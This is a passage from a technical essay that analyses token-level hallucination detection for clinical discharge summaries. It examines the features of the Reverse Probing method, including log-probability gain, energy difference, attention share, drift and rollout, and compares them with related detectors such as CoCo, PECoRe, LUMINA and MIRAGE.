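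Both divergences show that the record changed the predictions, but like entropy, they don't show whether the change favored the word in the summary. In the atenolol example, the KL divergence would be above 2, more than the rough value for "artificial tears". A large divergence suggests that the record supplied the word if the gain is positive, or a different word if the gain is negative, as happens when a summary contradicts the record. A small divergence means the record barely changed the predictions at that position.

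### The energy difference

The energy of a prediction comes directly from the raw scores. If z(v) is the raw score of token v, the energy is

E = −ln [sum over v of e^z(v)]

and the energy difference is E − E⁻, the energy with the record minus the energy without it. High raw scores give low energy, so a negative difference means that the scores rose overall when the model had the record. Xiao and colleagues found the energy difference to be one of the most consistently important features in their classifier, so its meaning deserves some care.

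Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which may contain useful information. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues for using raw scores to detect hallucinations for this reason. It says that probability-based measures fail to capture the model's inherent uncertainty, and reports better detection with energy on several benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues write in one place that a large positive energy difference means the record has made the distribution less peaked, so the token has weaker support. In their conclusion, they say the energy difference captures how much the record shifts the entire output distribution. Neither description is exact, as an example with a three-token vocabulary shows.

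| Raw scores | Probabilities | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | −2.41 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | −5.41 |
| 1.31, 1.31, 1.31 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | −2.41 |

Every score is 3 higher in the second row than in the first. The probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the energy falls by 3. If the first row were the pass without the record and the second the pass with it, the log-probability gain, the entropy change and both divergences would be zero, and the energy difference would be −3. The third row has the same energy as the first, but its distribution is uniform.

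The energy difference therefore can't be calculated from the probabilities alone, and it can miss a change in the distribution or indicate one that didn't happen. The KL divergence fits the description in the paper's conclusion much better.

#### How the energy difference relates to the gain

The logarithm of a token's probability equals its raw score plus the energy, ln p(t) = z(t) + E. This follows from the definition of softmax, and Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, use it in their account of energy scores. Subtracting the equation for the pass without the record from the one for the pass with it gives

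gain = change in the token's raw score + energy difference

For "artificial tears" the gain is 3.40, and the record raises the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.60. Suppose its raw score without the record is 14.0. With the same change in probability, the energy difference is −3.0 if the record raises the score to 20.4, zero if it raises it to 17.4, and +2.0 if it raises it to 15.4. The last case would be a sign of weaker support under the paper's first description, even though the word has become thirty times as likely.

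#### The part that the probabilities do not show

Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, splits the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores into two parts. The first is the average of the scores, which is a shift common to all of them. The second is the same logarithm computed after subtracting that average from every score. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the second part is 1.41. For 5, 4 and 3, the average is 4 and the second part is still 1.41. The energy is minus the sum of the two parts.

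The probabilities determine the rest of the energy, which equals minus the average of ln p(v) over the whole vocabulary. This average gives every token the same weight, and nearly all tokens are a poor fit at any position. So even this part of the energy mostly reflects how unlikely the unlikely tokens are, and is a weak indicator of whether one candidate stands out.

Adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. Kim shows that it doesn't change the usual training loss either, so ordinary training doesn't control this common shift. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that the average raw score is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the model's final hidden state and the average of its output embeddings. An output embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to score one token of its vocabulary. In trained models the average output embedding is typically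 well away from zero, so when the record changes the hidden state, it can change the average score too, and so the shift can vary.

The energy difference can therefore contain information about how the model responds to the record. It measures movement of the final hidden state along one direction, mixed with a change in the shape of the distribution. The mathematics does not guarantee that this movement differs between supported and unsupported words, so this has to be tested empirically. The results may vary between reader models because the direction is a by-product of training.

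The shift can also be just noise. Yang and colleagues studied classifiers for networks of linked items, such as papers connected by citations, and used energy to find items unlike the training data. They argue that uncontrolled shifts produce extreme energy scores, which spread to neighboring items and impair detection. They added training terms that limit the shift and the overall size of the raw scores. In one kind of test on three datasets, their false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection averaged 28.4 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method. This fix requires retraining, so it can't limit the shifts in a frozen reader model.

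How a model was trained also matters. Some developers add a penalty called z-loss, which pushes the logarithm of the summed exponentials towards zero to keep training stable. Stollenwerk and colleagues list the OLMo models and Chameleon among those trained with it. Energy in such a model should stay closer to zero, so adding the record could change it less. All six reader models that Xiao and colleagues tested belong to the Llama and Mistral families, so their results don't establish how well the energy difference works in other families.

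Subtracting the average raw score at each position before computing the energy would test whether the shift common to all the raw scores is useful. The subtraction removes that shift but leaves every probability unchanged. If a classifier trained on the altered energy did just as well, the shift would not be what makes the energy useful. If it did worse, the raw scores would contain evidence of support that the probabilities lack.

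The shift also determines which models can serve as readers. Commercial language-model services usually return log-probabilities without raw scores, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes, and nobody can recover the raw scores directly from them. Computing the full energy difference therefore requires a model that gives access to its raw scores, such as one with open weights. The log-probability gain requires only the probability of each summary token in the two passes.

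### What the two passes compare, and what they cost

Reverse Probing compares the model's output scores, and the probabilities derived from them, with and without the record. Xiao and colleagues present the method as a comparison of internal activations, but its hidden-state and attention features come only from the pass with the record. Attention to the record can't be measured in the other pass, which has no record. Hidden states exist in both passes, and a program could subtract one from the other at each token, but the published method doesn't do this. The energy difference captures a little of this missing comparison through the common shift.

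The comparisons are also a small part of the classifier's input. In the largest feature set for the smaller reader models, 16 of the 454 features, in four groups, compare the distributions p, p⁻ and p⁰. The two smallest sets, with 93 and 120 features, have only three such features: the changes in probability, entropy and energy. The log-probability gain first appears in the 204-feature set.

At least five of the 16 features repeat another in a different form. The information gain from the record is the entropy change with its sign reversed, as Xiao and colleagues note. Dividing it by H⁰, a constant, adds no information. The relative contribution of the record is [p(t) − p⁻(t)] / p⁻(t), or the ratio of the two probabilities minus one. It puts tokens in the same order as the gain, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A classifier built from decision trees splits each feature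 at a threshold, so two features that order the tokens identically give it the same information.

The method reads each summary twice, once with the patient's record and once without. The pass with the record takes more computation because its input is several times longer, and a longer record would lengthen only that pass. Xiao and colleagues report that 100 summaries take about 17 minutes on a single high-end Nvidia B200 graphics processor. About 2 of those minutes go to training the classifier, which leaves about 9 seconds per summary for the two passes and feature extraction. The methods they tested that repeatedly sample new text take four to five minutes per summary. A hospital would train the classifier once for its chosen reader model. Each new summary would then need only the two passes, feature extraction and a quick run of the classifier.

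## Why a missing effect of the record can reveal an unsupported statement, and when it misleads

If the source record supports a patient-specific word, such as a drug name, adding the record should make that word more likely. If the two-pass comparison shows no such increase, the record probably doesn't support the word. Xiao and colleagues rely on this argument when they write that, for an unsupported token, "removing the BHC changes little".

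The first step has exceptions. Some supported words have little or no gain, and a detector that uses the argument alone will flag them by mistake. The argument also does not show that a word with a gain is supported, because a record can make a word more likely without supporting the statement around it.

A missing gain is weaker evidence that a token is unsupported when many supported tokens lack a gain too. Suppose that 90 percent of unsupported tokens show almost no gain, and that half of the supported ones don't either, because words like "of" and "the" make up so much of any text. In the doctor-written set, where 7.33 percent of tokens are unsupported, only about 12 percent of the tokens without a gain would then be unsupported. In the machine-written set, it would be under 4 percent. If only 5 percent of supported tokens lacked a gain, these figures would rise to 59 and 27 percent.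 A detector therefore benefits a great deal from recognizing the harmless words that show no gain.

### An early version for news summaries

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, worked out a version of the argument for news. They reasoned that a summarization model draws on the source document and on language habits from its training. If "green leaves" was common in the training text, the model may write "green leaves" about a document that describes red maple leaves. To isolate the document's effect, they take the combined effect of document and habits and subtract the effect of the habits alone:

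[Y(document, habits) − Y(neither)] − [Y(habits) − Y(neither)] = Y(document, habits) − Y(habits)

Y is the model's output, in practice the probability of a word in the summary. The "neither" term can't be measured, because a model can't be run without what it learned in training, but it isn't needed because it cancels.

Their metric, CoCo, averages this difference over key words such as nouns and verbs. It ignores conjunctions and similar words, whose high probabilities would otherwise dominate the score. In one example, the document says that Tiger Woods practiced at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". Compared with a copy in which Xie and colleagues had hidden the relevant parts, the full document raised the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and "Augusta" by 0.41, but "American" by only 0.03. Woods is American, so the low score marks a true statement that the document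 doesn't support, much like the advice on metoprolol.

### Supported and harmless words that the record barely affects

The table uses invented probabilities for four words that a detector should leave alone.

| Word and sentence | Reason for the small gain | Without record | With record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prescribed" in "Take your medications as prescribed" | Stock phrase | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
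| "fever" in "Call your doctor if you develop a fever" | General advice | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| "pneumonia" in "Your pneumonia has improved" | An earlier sentence of the summary names it | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| "aspirin" in "After your heart attack we gave you aspirin" | Usual treatment, also in the record | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |

Stock phrases are the easiest to deal with because their probability is high both with and without the record. Xiao and colleagues call a token "fluent, but not grounded" when the surrounding text alone makes it predictable. That description fits the word "prescribed", but it doesn't justify flagging it.

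General advice is harder to distinguish from invented statements. Many symptoms could follow "if you develop a", so "fever" has only a moderate probability there, with or without the record. The same would be true of an invented symptom in "You came in with a fever". The annotators accepted general advice, so a detector has to tell the two apart by the surrounding wording, which the gain does not capture.

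The record adds little to the prediction of "pneumonia" once the summary has named the illness, because both passes include the summary's earlier sentences. The evidence that the record supports the word is the gain at its first mention. Repetition also hides inventions. If the first "metoprolol" in a summary is invented, the second will be easy to predict in both passes and will look like part of a stock phrase.

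The gain can't exceed −ln p⁻(t), because a probability can't exceed 1. For "aspirin", with a probability of 0.60 without the record, the gain can be at most 0.51, however plainly the record names the drug. For "artificial tears", at 0.02, the limit was 3.91. A reader model with more medical knowledge will predict more of the usual treatments without any record, which lowers the maximum gain for those words.

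Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often a model gets a context-dependent word right without the context. They tested English-to-French translation, where "they" becomes "ils" or "elles" depending on whom an earlier sentence mentioned. The table gives the results for the larger of their two English–French models, after they trained it to use preceding sentences.

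| Test | Right with context | Right only with context | Share of right answers that didn't need the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| Pronouns in handcrafted examples | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Word choice in handcrafted examples | 38% | 10% | 74% |

The translation model didn't need the context when its default choice, such as the masculine pronoun or the most common sense of a word, happened to be right. Sarti and colleagues then tested their method, PECoRe, which removes the context, feeds the same translation back to the model and looks for words whose predictions change. Measures based on the probability of the actual word, including the log-probability gain, worked well on the examples that needed the context and less well on the full tests. The percentages won't carry over to discharge summaries, but a reader model that expects aspirin after a heart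 attack can predict it without the record, just as a translation model that expects "ils" can predict it without the context.

A supported word can also have no gain because the reader model fails to connect it with the record. A clinician might write "s/p lap chole" in the Brief Hospital Course, and the patient summary might say that surgeons removed the gallbladder. The record supports this statement, but a model that doesn't understand the abbreviation will not assign "gallbladder" a higher probability after reading it. Patient summaries translate clinical shorthand into everyday language throughout, so a weak reader model could miss the support for many words.

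### Unsupported words that the record makes more likely

The opposite error is more dangerous for a patient, because the detector treats a wrong statement as sound. These probabilities are invented too.

| Word and sentence | Content of the record | Without record | With record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "metformin" in "Continue taking metformin" | Type 2 diabetes, no drug named | 0.01 | 0.30 | +3.40 |
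| "clot" in "The scan showed a clot" | The scan showed no clot | 0.02 | 0.20 | +2.30 |
| "breast cancer" in "your history of breast cancer" | The patient's mother had breast cancer | 0.01 | 0.25 | +3.22 |
| "25" in "Take metoprolol 25 mg" | 25 mg on arrival, 50 mg at discharge | 0.15 | 0.40 | +0.98 |

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes, so a record that mentions the disease raises the model's probability of "metformin" even if the patient never took it. Whether the comparison catches this error depends partly on whether the summary has already mentioned diabetes. If it has, both passes contain the diagnosis, and the probability of "metformin" might be 0.28 without the record and 0.30 with it. The gain drops to 0.07, and the drug correctly appears unsupported.

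When a summary drops a negation, the missing word can't be scored, but a nearby word can score low. If the summary reads "The scan showed a clot" and the record contains a negative scan, the record makes "no" very likely after "showed" and "a" unlikely. The probability of "a" might fall from 0.40 without the record to 0.05 with it, a gain of −2.08. The low score is then on "a", while "clot" looks well supported. An added negation is easier to catch because the negation itself can be scored. If the record reports a clot and the summary tells the patient there was no clot, the record makes "no" less likely.

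In the breast cancer example, every important word is in the record, and only the link between the illness and the person is wrong. PECoRe found similar errors in translation. In one text, a mob of market women had forced the king and Madame Elizabeth back to Paris. The model translated the next "they", which referred to the royal pair, as the feminine "elles" because of the market women. In another text, a rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00" after an earlier sentence gave a starting time of 10:00. Both mistakes depended on the context, since without it the model got the pronoun right and wrote the score as "26".

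When the record contains two doses, it makes both numbers more likely. Comparing the candidates for the dose's position in the summary helps, because if "50" has a probability of 0.55 there, "25" ranks only second. But correct words often rank second too. For example, when a patient takes two drugs at home, the summary can name either one first.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, compared how well a related signal detects additions and contradictions. They start from the same premise, that the source makes faithful words predictable but not invented ones. Their method hides one word of the output at a time. A small model then compares its internal representation of the gap with that of each word in the source, and the method flags the hidden word if the best match scores below 0.68. They trained and tested it on the question answers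 and news summaries in RAGTruth.

| Type of error | Share found, both tasks | Share found, news summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Evident addition | 75.8% | 50.1% |
| Subtle addition | 82.9% | 37.7% |
| Evident contradiction | 15.8% | 16.6% |
| Subtle contradiction | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Yamada and Arase explain that a contradiction usually matches the source well because the source has a closely related passage. In one answer, the method caught the phrase "twenty or more employees", where the source has "four to fifteen". The best match was 0.471. In another, it missed the false claim that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws, which the source reports it opposed. The best match was 0.787 because the words around "urged" and "oppose" were so similar.

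The log-probability gain should do better on that last example because it depends on the exact word, and a source that makes "opposed" likely should make "urged" less likely. Nobody can check this against the published results for discharge summaries, since Xiao and colleagues don't break them down by error type. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal a weakness here either. Only about 6 percent of the marked spans in either set are labeled as contradicted facts, so a detector could miss all of them and still find the rest.

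### The later words of an invented phrase

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) includes an annotation guide with the example "We performed an esophageal-gastro-duodenoscopy (EGD)", where the record mentions no such procedure. An EGD is a camera examination of the gullet, stomach and upper bowel. The annotators mark the full name and the abbreviation as one error, which may be ten or more tokens long. Most of these tokens will have a gain near zero, like the later tokens of "metoprolol", because the first one or two determine the rest.

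van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured this effect in 500 one-sentence news summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. They tested BART, a model with broad training on text before it learned to summarize, and a second model that had learned only from these news articles and summaries. The table shows the average log-probability of each group of words when the model had the article.

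| Model | Supported words | First word of an unsupported span | Later words of the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | −2.15 | −3.48 | −2.35 |
| Model trained only on the news data | −3.58 | −5.62 | −5.01 |

For BART, the later words of an unsupported span were almost as predictable as supported words. In both models, entropy also fell after the first unsupported word, from 4.20 to 3.74 in one and from 3.11 to 2.45 in the other. These later values are close to those for supported words (3.81 and 2.39). The paper's text and its table disagree about which model each set of entropy figures belongs to. In the table above, the model with less training predicted the later words less well. Present-day reader models have far more training than BART, so they probably predict the later words even better.

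Van der Poel and colleagues also used the log-probability gain to steer a model while it wrote. Researchers working on chatbots had used the same subtraction to discourage replies that would suit any question. Van der Poel and colleagues subtracted only part of the log-probability without the article, and only where entropy was above about 3.6. Applying the full gain everywhere lowered a measure of overlap with the human-written summaries by 3.13 percent, while the restricted version lowered it by 0.977 percent. This fits the earlier point that many correct words have small gains.

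Rescoring the 500 human-written summaries this way lowered BART's scores by an average of 0.13 for the first word of an unsupported span. Later words in the span again resembled supported words, with an average drop of 0.07 for both. The published formula should raise scores because it subtracts a negative number, so only the differences between groups are informative.

The effect on new summaries was small. One automatic measure of factual accuracy rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, while another fell for both. In summarizing an article about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, the weaker model, using the new method, wrote that the crash had "killed a couple". The word may have come from the driver's admission in the article that he drank "a couple of pints". If so, this is another case of a source raising the probability of a wrong word.

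### What to put in the record's place

Every version of the argument needs a baseline to compare the record with. Xiao and colleagues leave the record out, which removes both the patient's facts and the evidence that the text comes from a hospital. Any hospital record might make "ophthalmology" more likely, whatever was wrong with the patient, so part of a positive gain can come from the kind of document. This effect should be largest in the first sentences, before the summary itself makes clear what kind of text it is.

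An empty input can also be a problem if the model was not trained on such inputs. Xie and colleagues warn that a summarization model given no document may assign nearly every word a probability close to zero. The difference p(t) − p⁻(t) is then close to p(t), and the comparison no longer corrects for the model's language habits. Sarti and colleagues avoided this by training their translation models on examples with zero to four preceding sentences. The reader models in Reverse Probing were trained to continue text of all kinds, so this problem should affect them less than it would a specialized summarizer.

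CoCo hides only part of the document, which preserves its subject and style. Xie and colleagues tried hiding the relevant words, five-word stretches around them, the sentences containing them, and the whole document. They measured how well CoCo's scores correlated with people's judgments of factual consistency.

| Hidden part | CNN/Daily Mail (235 summaries) | XSum (239 summaries) | SummEval (1,200 summaries) |
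|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Five-word stretches | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Sentences | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Whole document | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Best earlier metric | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Their explanation for the pattern is that a model can work out a single hidden word from its neighbors, while hiding too much brings back the problem of the empty input. But the differences are small, and with about 240 summaries, sampling error alone could produce much of the 0.05 gap between hiding words and hiding sentences on XSum. All the correlations on XSum are also weak, since even 0.24 corresponds to only about 6 percent of the variation in people's judgments.

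*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) scores text that a model wrote from supplied documents. It compares the model's predictions given those documents with its predictions given documents from another example. The distance between the two sets of predictions accounts for how similar the tokens are, so a shift from "doctor" to "physician" counts for less than a shift from "doctor" to "Tuesday". LUMINA combines this distance with a measure of how much the prediction changes between the model's layers, and averages the result over the response.

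Yeh and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth, depending on the model, and from 0.92 to 0.99 on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The choice of substitute document hardly affected the AUROC, which had a standard deviation below 0.0025 across five random documents.

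Hospital records would be a harder test, because they resemble each other much more than random documents do. The table below gives invented probabilities for the word "pneumonia" in "You came in with pneumonia". With the patient's own record, the word has a probability of 0.60 if the record names pneumonia and 0.002 if it names a kidney stone.

| In the record's place | Probability of "pneumonia" | Gain if the record names pneumonia | Gain if the record names a kidney stone |
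|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | +3.40 | −2.30 |
| Record of a patient with a broken hip | 0.002 | +5.70 | 0.00 |
| Record of another patient with pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.00 | −5.70 |

A record of a broken hip makes "pneumonia" as unlikely as a record of a kidney stone does, so a contradiction has a gain of zero instead of a clearly negative one. If the substitute record comes from another patient with pneumonia, it cancels the gain of a well-supported pneumonia diagnosis. Common illnesses and drugs appear in a large share of hospital records, so a single substitute would often share some facts with the patient's own record. Averaging over several substitutes would reduce the problem, but each one requires another pass through the model. Leaving the record out avoids this overlap, but the gain then also includes the effect of the document type.

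Another weakness of LUMINA is that its distance, like the divergences between the two passes, ignores which word the text contains. If the record shifts the model toward "atenolol" but the summary has "metoprolol", LUMINA would still count the shift as use of the record. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA had missed, and it put 64 percent of them in a category for summaries that mostly followed their source but contradicted it in places. Averaging over the whole response partly explains these misses, since a few wrong words have little effect on the mean. Scoring each word separately would fix the averaging problem, but it would still count the shift toward atenolol as use of the record.

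### Dependence and support

The two-pass comparison measures dependence, which is how much the reader model's prediction of a word relies on the record. A clinician checking a summary wants to know about support, which is whether the record contains or implies the statement. In the first table, the record supports "aspirin", although the model's prediction of the word depends little on it. The prediction of "breast cancer" in the second table does depend on the record, even though the record doesn't support the statement.

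Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, likewise point out that a document can imply an answer without having influenced it, because the model may have used knowledge from its training. Their method, MIRAGE, applies PECoRe to answers a model wrote from retrieved documents. It finds the words whose predictions change when it removes the documents, then traces each word to the parts of the documents that contributed most.

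In short factual answers, the documents an answer depended on were mostly the ones that supported it. Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with people's judgments about which documents supported 1,144 answers in five languages. MIRAGE matched those judgments 83.4 percent of the time, and 86.7 percent after tuning on 142 labeled examples. A much larger model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, matched them 84.2 percent of the time with English translations and 68.0 percent without.

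These answers were a favorable selection, because Qi and colleagues kept only those that their model would have written by itself, about a quarter of the test set. They argue that feeding a model someone else's answer would probably make the results less valid. Reverse Probing routinely does this, since a doctor or another model wrote the summary. The objection is weaker there, because the aim is to check the text, not to explain how its author produced it. Yeh and colleagues also found that one model could often score another's responses well. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored responses written by Llama 3 with 8 billion about as well as Llama 3 did, or better.

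In one example from the MIRAGE paper, a missing effect revealed an unsupported statement that a judgment of support had missed. A model had written that people can prevent false burglar alarms by entering a code on the keypad. According to the document, the code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. The model that judged implication accepted the statement, probably because the wording was so similar, while MIRAGE found no document that the statement depended on.

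Several kinds of additional information could help with the failures described above:

- The probability with the record separates stock phrases from unsupported details, as it did for "of" and "metoprolol".
- The gain at the first mention of a fact, or at the first word of a phrase, could carry over to later mentions and later words. This would help with the repeated "pneumonia" and with the end of an invented procedure's name.
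- The word that the record makes most likely at a position can reveal a substitution, such as "no" where the summary has "a", or "50" where it has "25".
- The passage that a word depends on, which MIRAGE's second step identifies, would lead a reviewer from "breast cancer" to the sentence about the patient's mother. Someone, or another program, still has to read that sentence and notice whose illness it was.

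General advice, and drugs that the model infers from a diagnosis, would remain difficult even with all of these. They require judging the whole statement, and the reader model's hidden states may already contain part of that judgment. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested whether the hidden states of a model that only reads a response can be used to predict whether the supplied documents support it. A simple classifier on those states reached an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894, better than asking the same model directly. At a fixed cut-off, however, its F1 score fell from 0.763 to about 0.40 on responses from two models that hallucinated about 10 percent of the time, and unsupported tokens in discharge summaries are rarer than that.

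## Attention, hidden states and neighbouring words as further signals

The two-pass comparison has trouble with general advice, repeated words and the later words of an invented phrase. Reverse Probing adds signals that don't depend on the comparison. For the smaller reader models, 324 of its 454 features describe attention or hidden states in the pass with the record, and another 20 describe the words around the token.

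Xiao and colleagues take the attention weights and hidden states from the position where the model predicts a token, before it processes that token. After "continue your home dose of", these features are the same whether the next word is "metoprolol" or "atenolol", so the classifier has to combine them with the token's probability to judge the word.

### Attention on the record

Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. If a(i, j) is the weight that one head gives to position j when the model is at position i, two of the features are

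share on the record = sum of a(i, j) over all positions j in the record

attention entropy = −[sum of a(i, j) × ln a(i, j) over all positions j up to i]

The share should be high when the model draws on the record and low when it relies on the summary so far. Entropy is low when a few positions receive nearly all the weight. The invented example below has a record of four tokens followed by two summary tokens.

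| Head | Weights on the record | Weights on the summary | Share on the record | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.08 |

Heads A and B place the same share of their attention on the record, but only A concentrates that share on one word. Heads A and C have almost the same attention entropy, although C attends mainly to the summary.

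The share also depends on the token's position in the summary. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a 900-token record 99 percent of the weight near the tenth summary token and 84 percent near the 170th, whatever the words were. The listed features don't include this position, so the classifier can't easily correct for it. Xiao and colleagues also compute the share and entropy for only six heads, out of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter models. Those six may not include the heads that retrieve facts from the record.

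Drift measures how much a head's attention weights change from one layer to the next. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights, after a small adjustment that keeps every weight above zero. Xiao and colleagues reason that, for a well-supported token, attention should not need to shift as the layers refine the prediction. But drift counts every shift in attention, including shifts within the record. If A and B in the table were the same head in adjacent layers, the drift would be 0.68 even though the record's share stayed at 0.60.

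Matching heads across layers has a more basic problem. Head 8 in one layer has no special connection with head 8 in the next, because a developer could renumber the heads within a layer, along with their parameters, without changing the model's output. Drift, which accounts for 124 of the 454 features, is therefore partly a comparison of two unrelated heads. It may still differ between supported and unsupported tokens, but the stated reasoning doesn't explain why it should.

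Attention can also reach the record indirectly. After the first layer, a summary token's hidden state already contains information from the positions it attended to, so attention to that token passes on some of the record. Attention rollout estimates this by multiplying the weights of successive layers:

R = (½A + ½I) for the latest layer × … × (½A + ½I) for the first layer

A is the table of attention weights in each layer, and I, the identity matrix, represents what each position carries over unchanged. Suppose a summary mentions pneumonia twice. In one layer, 80 percent of the first mention's attention goes to the record. In the next, 90 percent of the second mention's attention goes to the first mention, and the second never attends to the record directly. Rollout halves both weights to account for I, then multiplies them, so it still attributes 0.45 × 0.40, or 18 percent, of the second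 mention to the record.

Rollout becomes less informative in deep layers. The record comes before the summary in the input, so its tokens can't attend to the summary, and weight that reaches the record stays there. If every summary token gives the record 40 percent of its attention in each layer, the accumulated share is 59 percent after four layers and over 99.9 percent after 32. If every token gives it only 20 percent, the shares are 34 and 97 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 3. Xiao and colleagues record the rollout at several depths, which keeps the more useful values from early layers.

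### Attention without support

A model can give high attention to the record even when the record doesn't support the word it predicts. For example, to predict what follows "your history of", a model may give most of its attention to "breast cancer" in the sentence about the patient's mother. A statement that contradicts the record can also involve as much attention to the record as a correct one.

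The weights are also an imperfect measure of how much information passes between positions. A head multiplies each weight by a vector that it computes from the corresponding position, and this vector can be small. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Ogasa and Arase cite earlier work in which frequent tokens often received high weights but contributed little because their vectors were small. Ogasa and Arase corrected the weights for vector size in their own detector. On news summaries, this raised F1 from 0.427 to 0.445 with one reader model and lowered it from 0.415 to 0.399 with another.

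Their detector uses only attention among the tokens of the finished text, not attention to the source. It measures how much attention each token receives from later ones, how evenly that attention is distributed, and how widely the token spreads its own. They tested it on the RAGTruth news summaries, where 2.9 percent of tokens are hallucinated, similar to the rate in the machine-written discharge summaries. A language model that they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.416. The older Lookback Lens method, which uses the ratio of attention to the source to attention to the new text, scored 0 because it learned to label nearly everything as supported. Adding its ratios to the new detector brought no improvement.

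Even the better detector found only 19 percent of the tokens in evident contradictions in the news summaries, compared with 51 percent of those in evident additions. Yamada and Arase's method, which compares representations instead of attention, was similarly weak at detecting contradictions.

### Attention in clinical summaries

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention can reveal poorly supported sentences without a trained classifier. As a model writes a summary, their system, ClinTrace, averages the model's attention weights over all layers and heads. For each token, it adds up the weight on each source sentence and keeps the highest total. It then combines these totals into a groundedness score for each summary sentence.

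HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra training on medical data, and Qwen3-8B, a general model, summarized 1,662 online consultations and 1,603 chest X-ray reports. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 38 percent of each model's sentences to be not fully supported. The table gives the AUROC for detecting those sentences.

| How the score combines the token totals | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
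| Mean | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Maximum | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| Median | 0.763 | 0.476 |
| Minimum | 0.752 | 0.451 |
| Standard deviation | 0.275 | 0.390 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.748 | 0.423 |
| For comparison: similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.764 | 0.697 |

Attention worked reasonably well for the medical model, though no better than a simple measure of text similarity. For the general model, it was close to guessing. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but the two models also belong to different generations of the Qwen family, which could explain it too. Comparing only one pair of models can't separate these explanations.

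The spread of attention within a sentence seems to be informative, although they conclude that it is of little use. Its AUROC is far below 0.5, which means that the ranking is informative but reversed. Correcting the order would give 0.725 for the medical model and 0.610 for the general one, which is higher than any other attention score for that model. Uneven attention within a sentence could therefore be a warning sign, if the pattern holds on new data.

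ClinTrace was much better at finding the relevant source passage. The source sentences it chose for Qwen3's summaries closely matched the judge's choices, with an F1 of 0.92 for X-ray reports and 0.88 for consultations. Attention can evidently help a reviewer find the right part of the record without showing whether that part supports the sentence.

Withholding the lowest-scoring 20 percent of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7 to 72.6 percent. These figures imply that about 82 percent of the withheld sentences were faulty, and that withholding them removed about 43 percent of all faulty sentences. More than a quarter of the remaining sentences were still not fully supported.

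A second clinical system, described in *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), scores each token by its attention to the source. The score, called AURA, is

AURA = average over heads of [attention on the source ÷ (attention on all positions + a tiny constant)]

Since the weights at each position already add up to one, this is almost exactly the share of attention on the record, averaged over heads. AgenticSum then averages the token scores over each sentence and flags the sentence if the average falls below a threshold or if a language model judges that the source doesn't support it. The judge's instructions rule out clinical inference, so its standard is stricter than the one used by the annotators of the discharge summaries.

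Piya and Beheshti added the judge because high attention doesn't establish that a statement is supported, and they acknowledge that attention can miss hallucinations. They evaluated the quality of the final summaries but didn't report how accurately AURA alone identifies unsupported sentences, so the system's results aren't evidence that the attention score works by itself.

### Size and change of hidden states

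For each layer, Reverse Probing records the average and standard deviation of the entries in the hidden state h, along with its length ‖h‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For each pair of neighboring layers, it measures change by the distance ‖h′ − h‖ between the two hidden states and by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Xiao and colleagues use these features to look for layers that align the text poorly with the clinical evidence.

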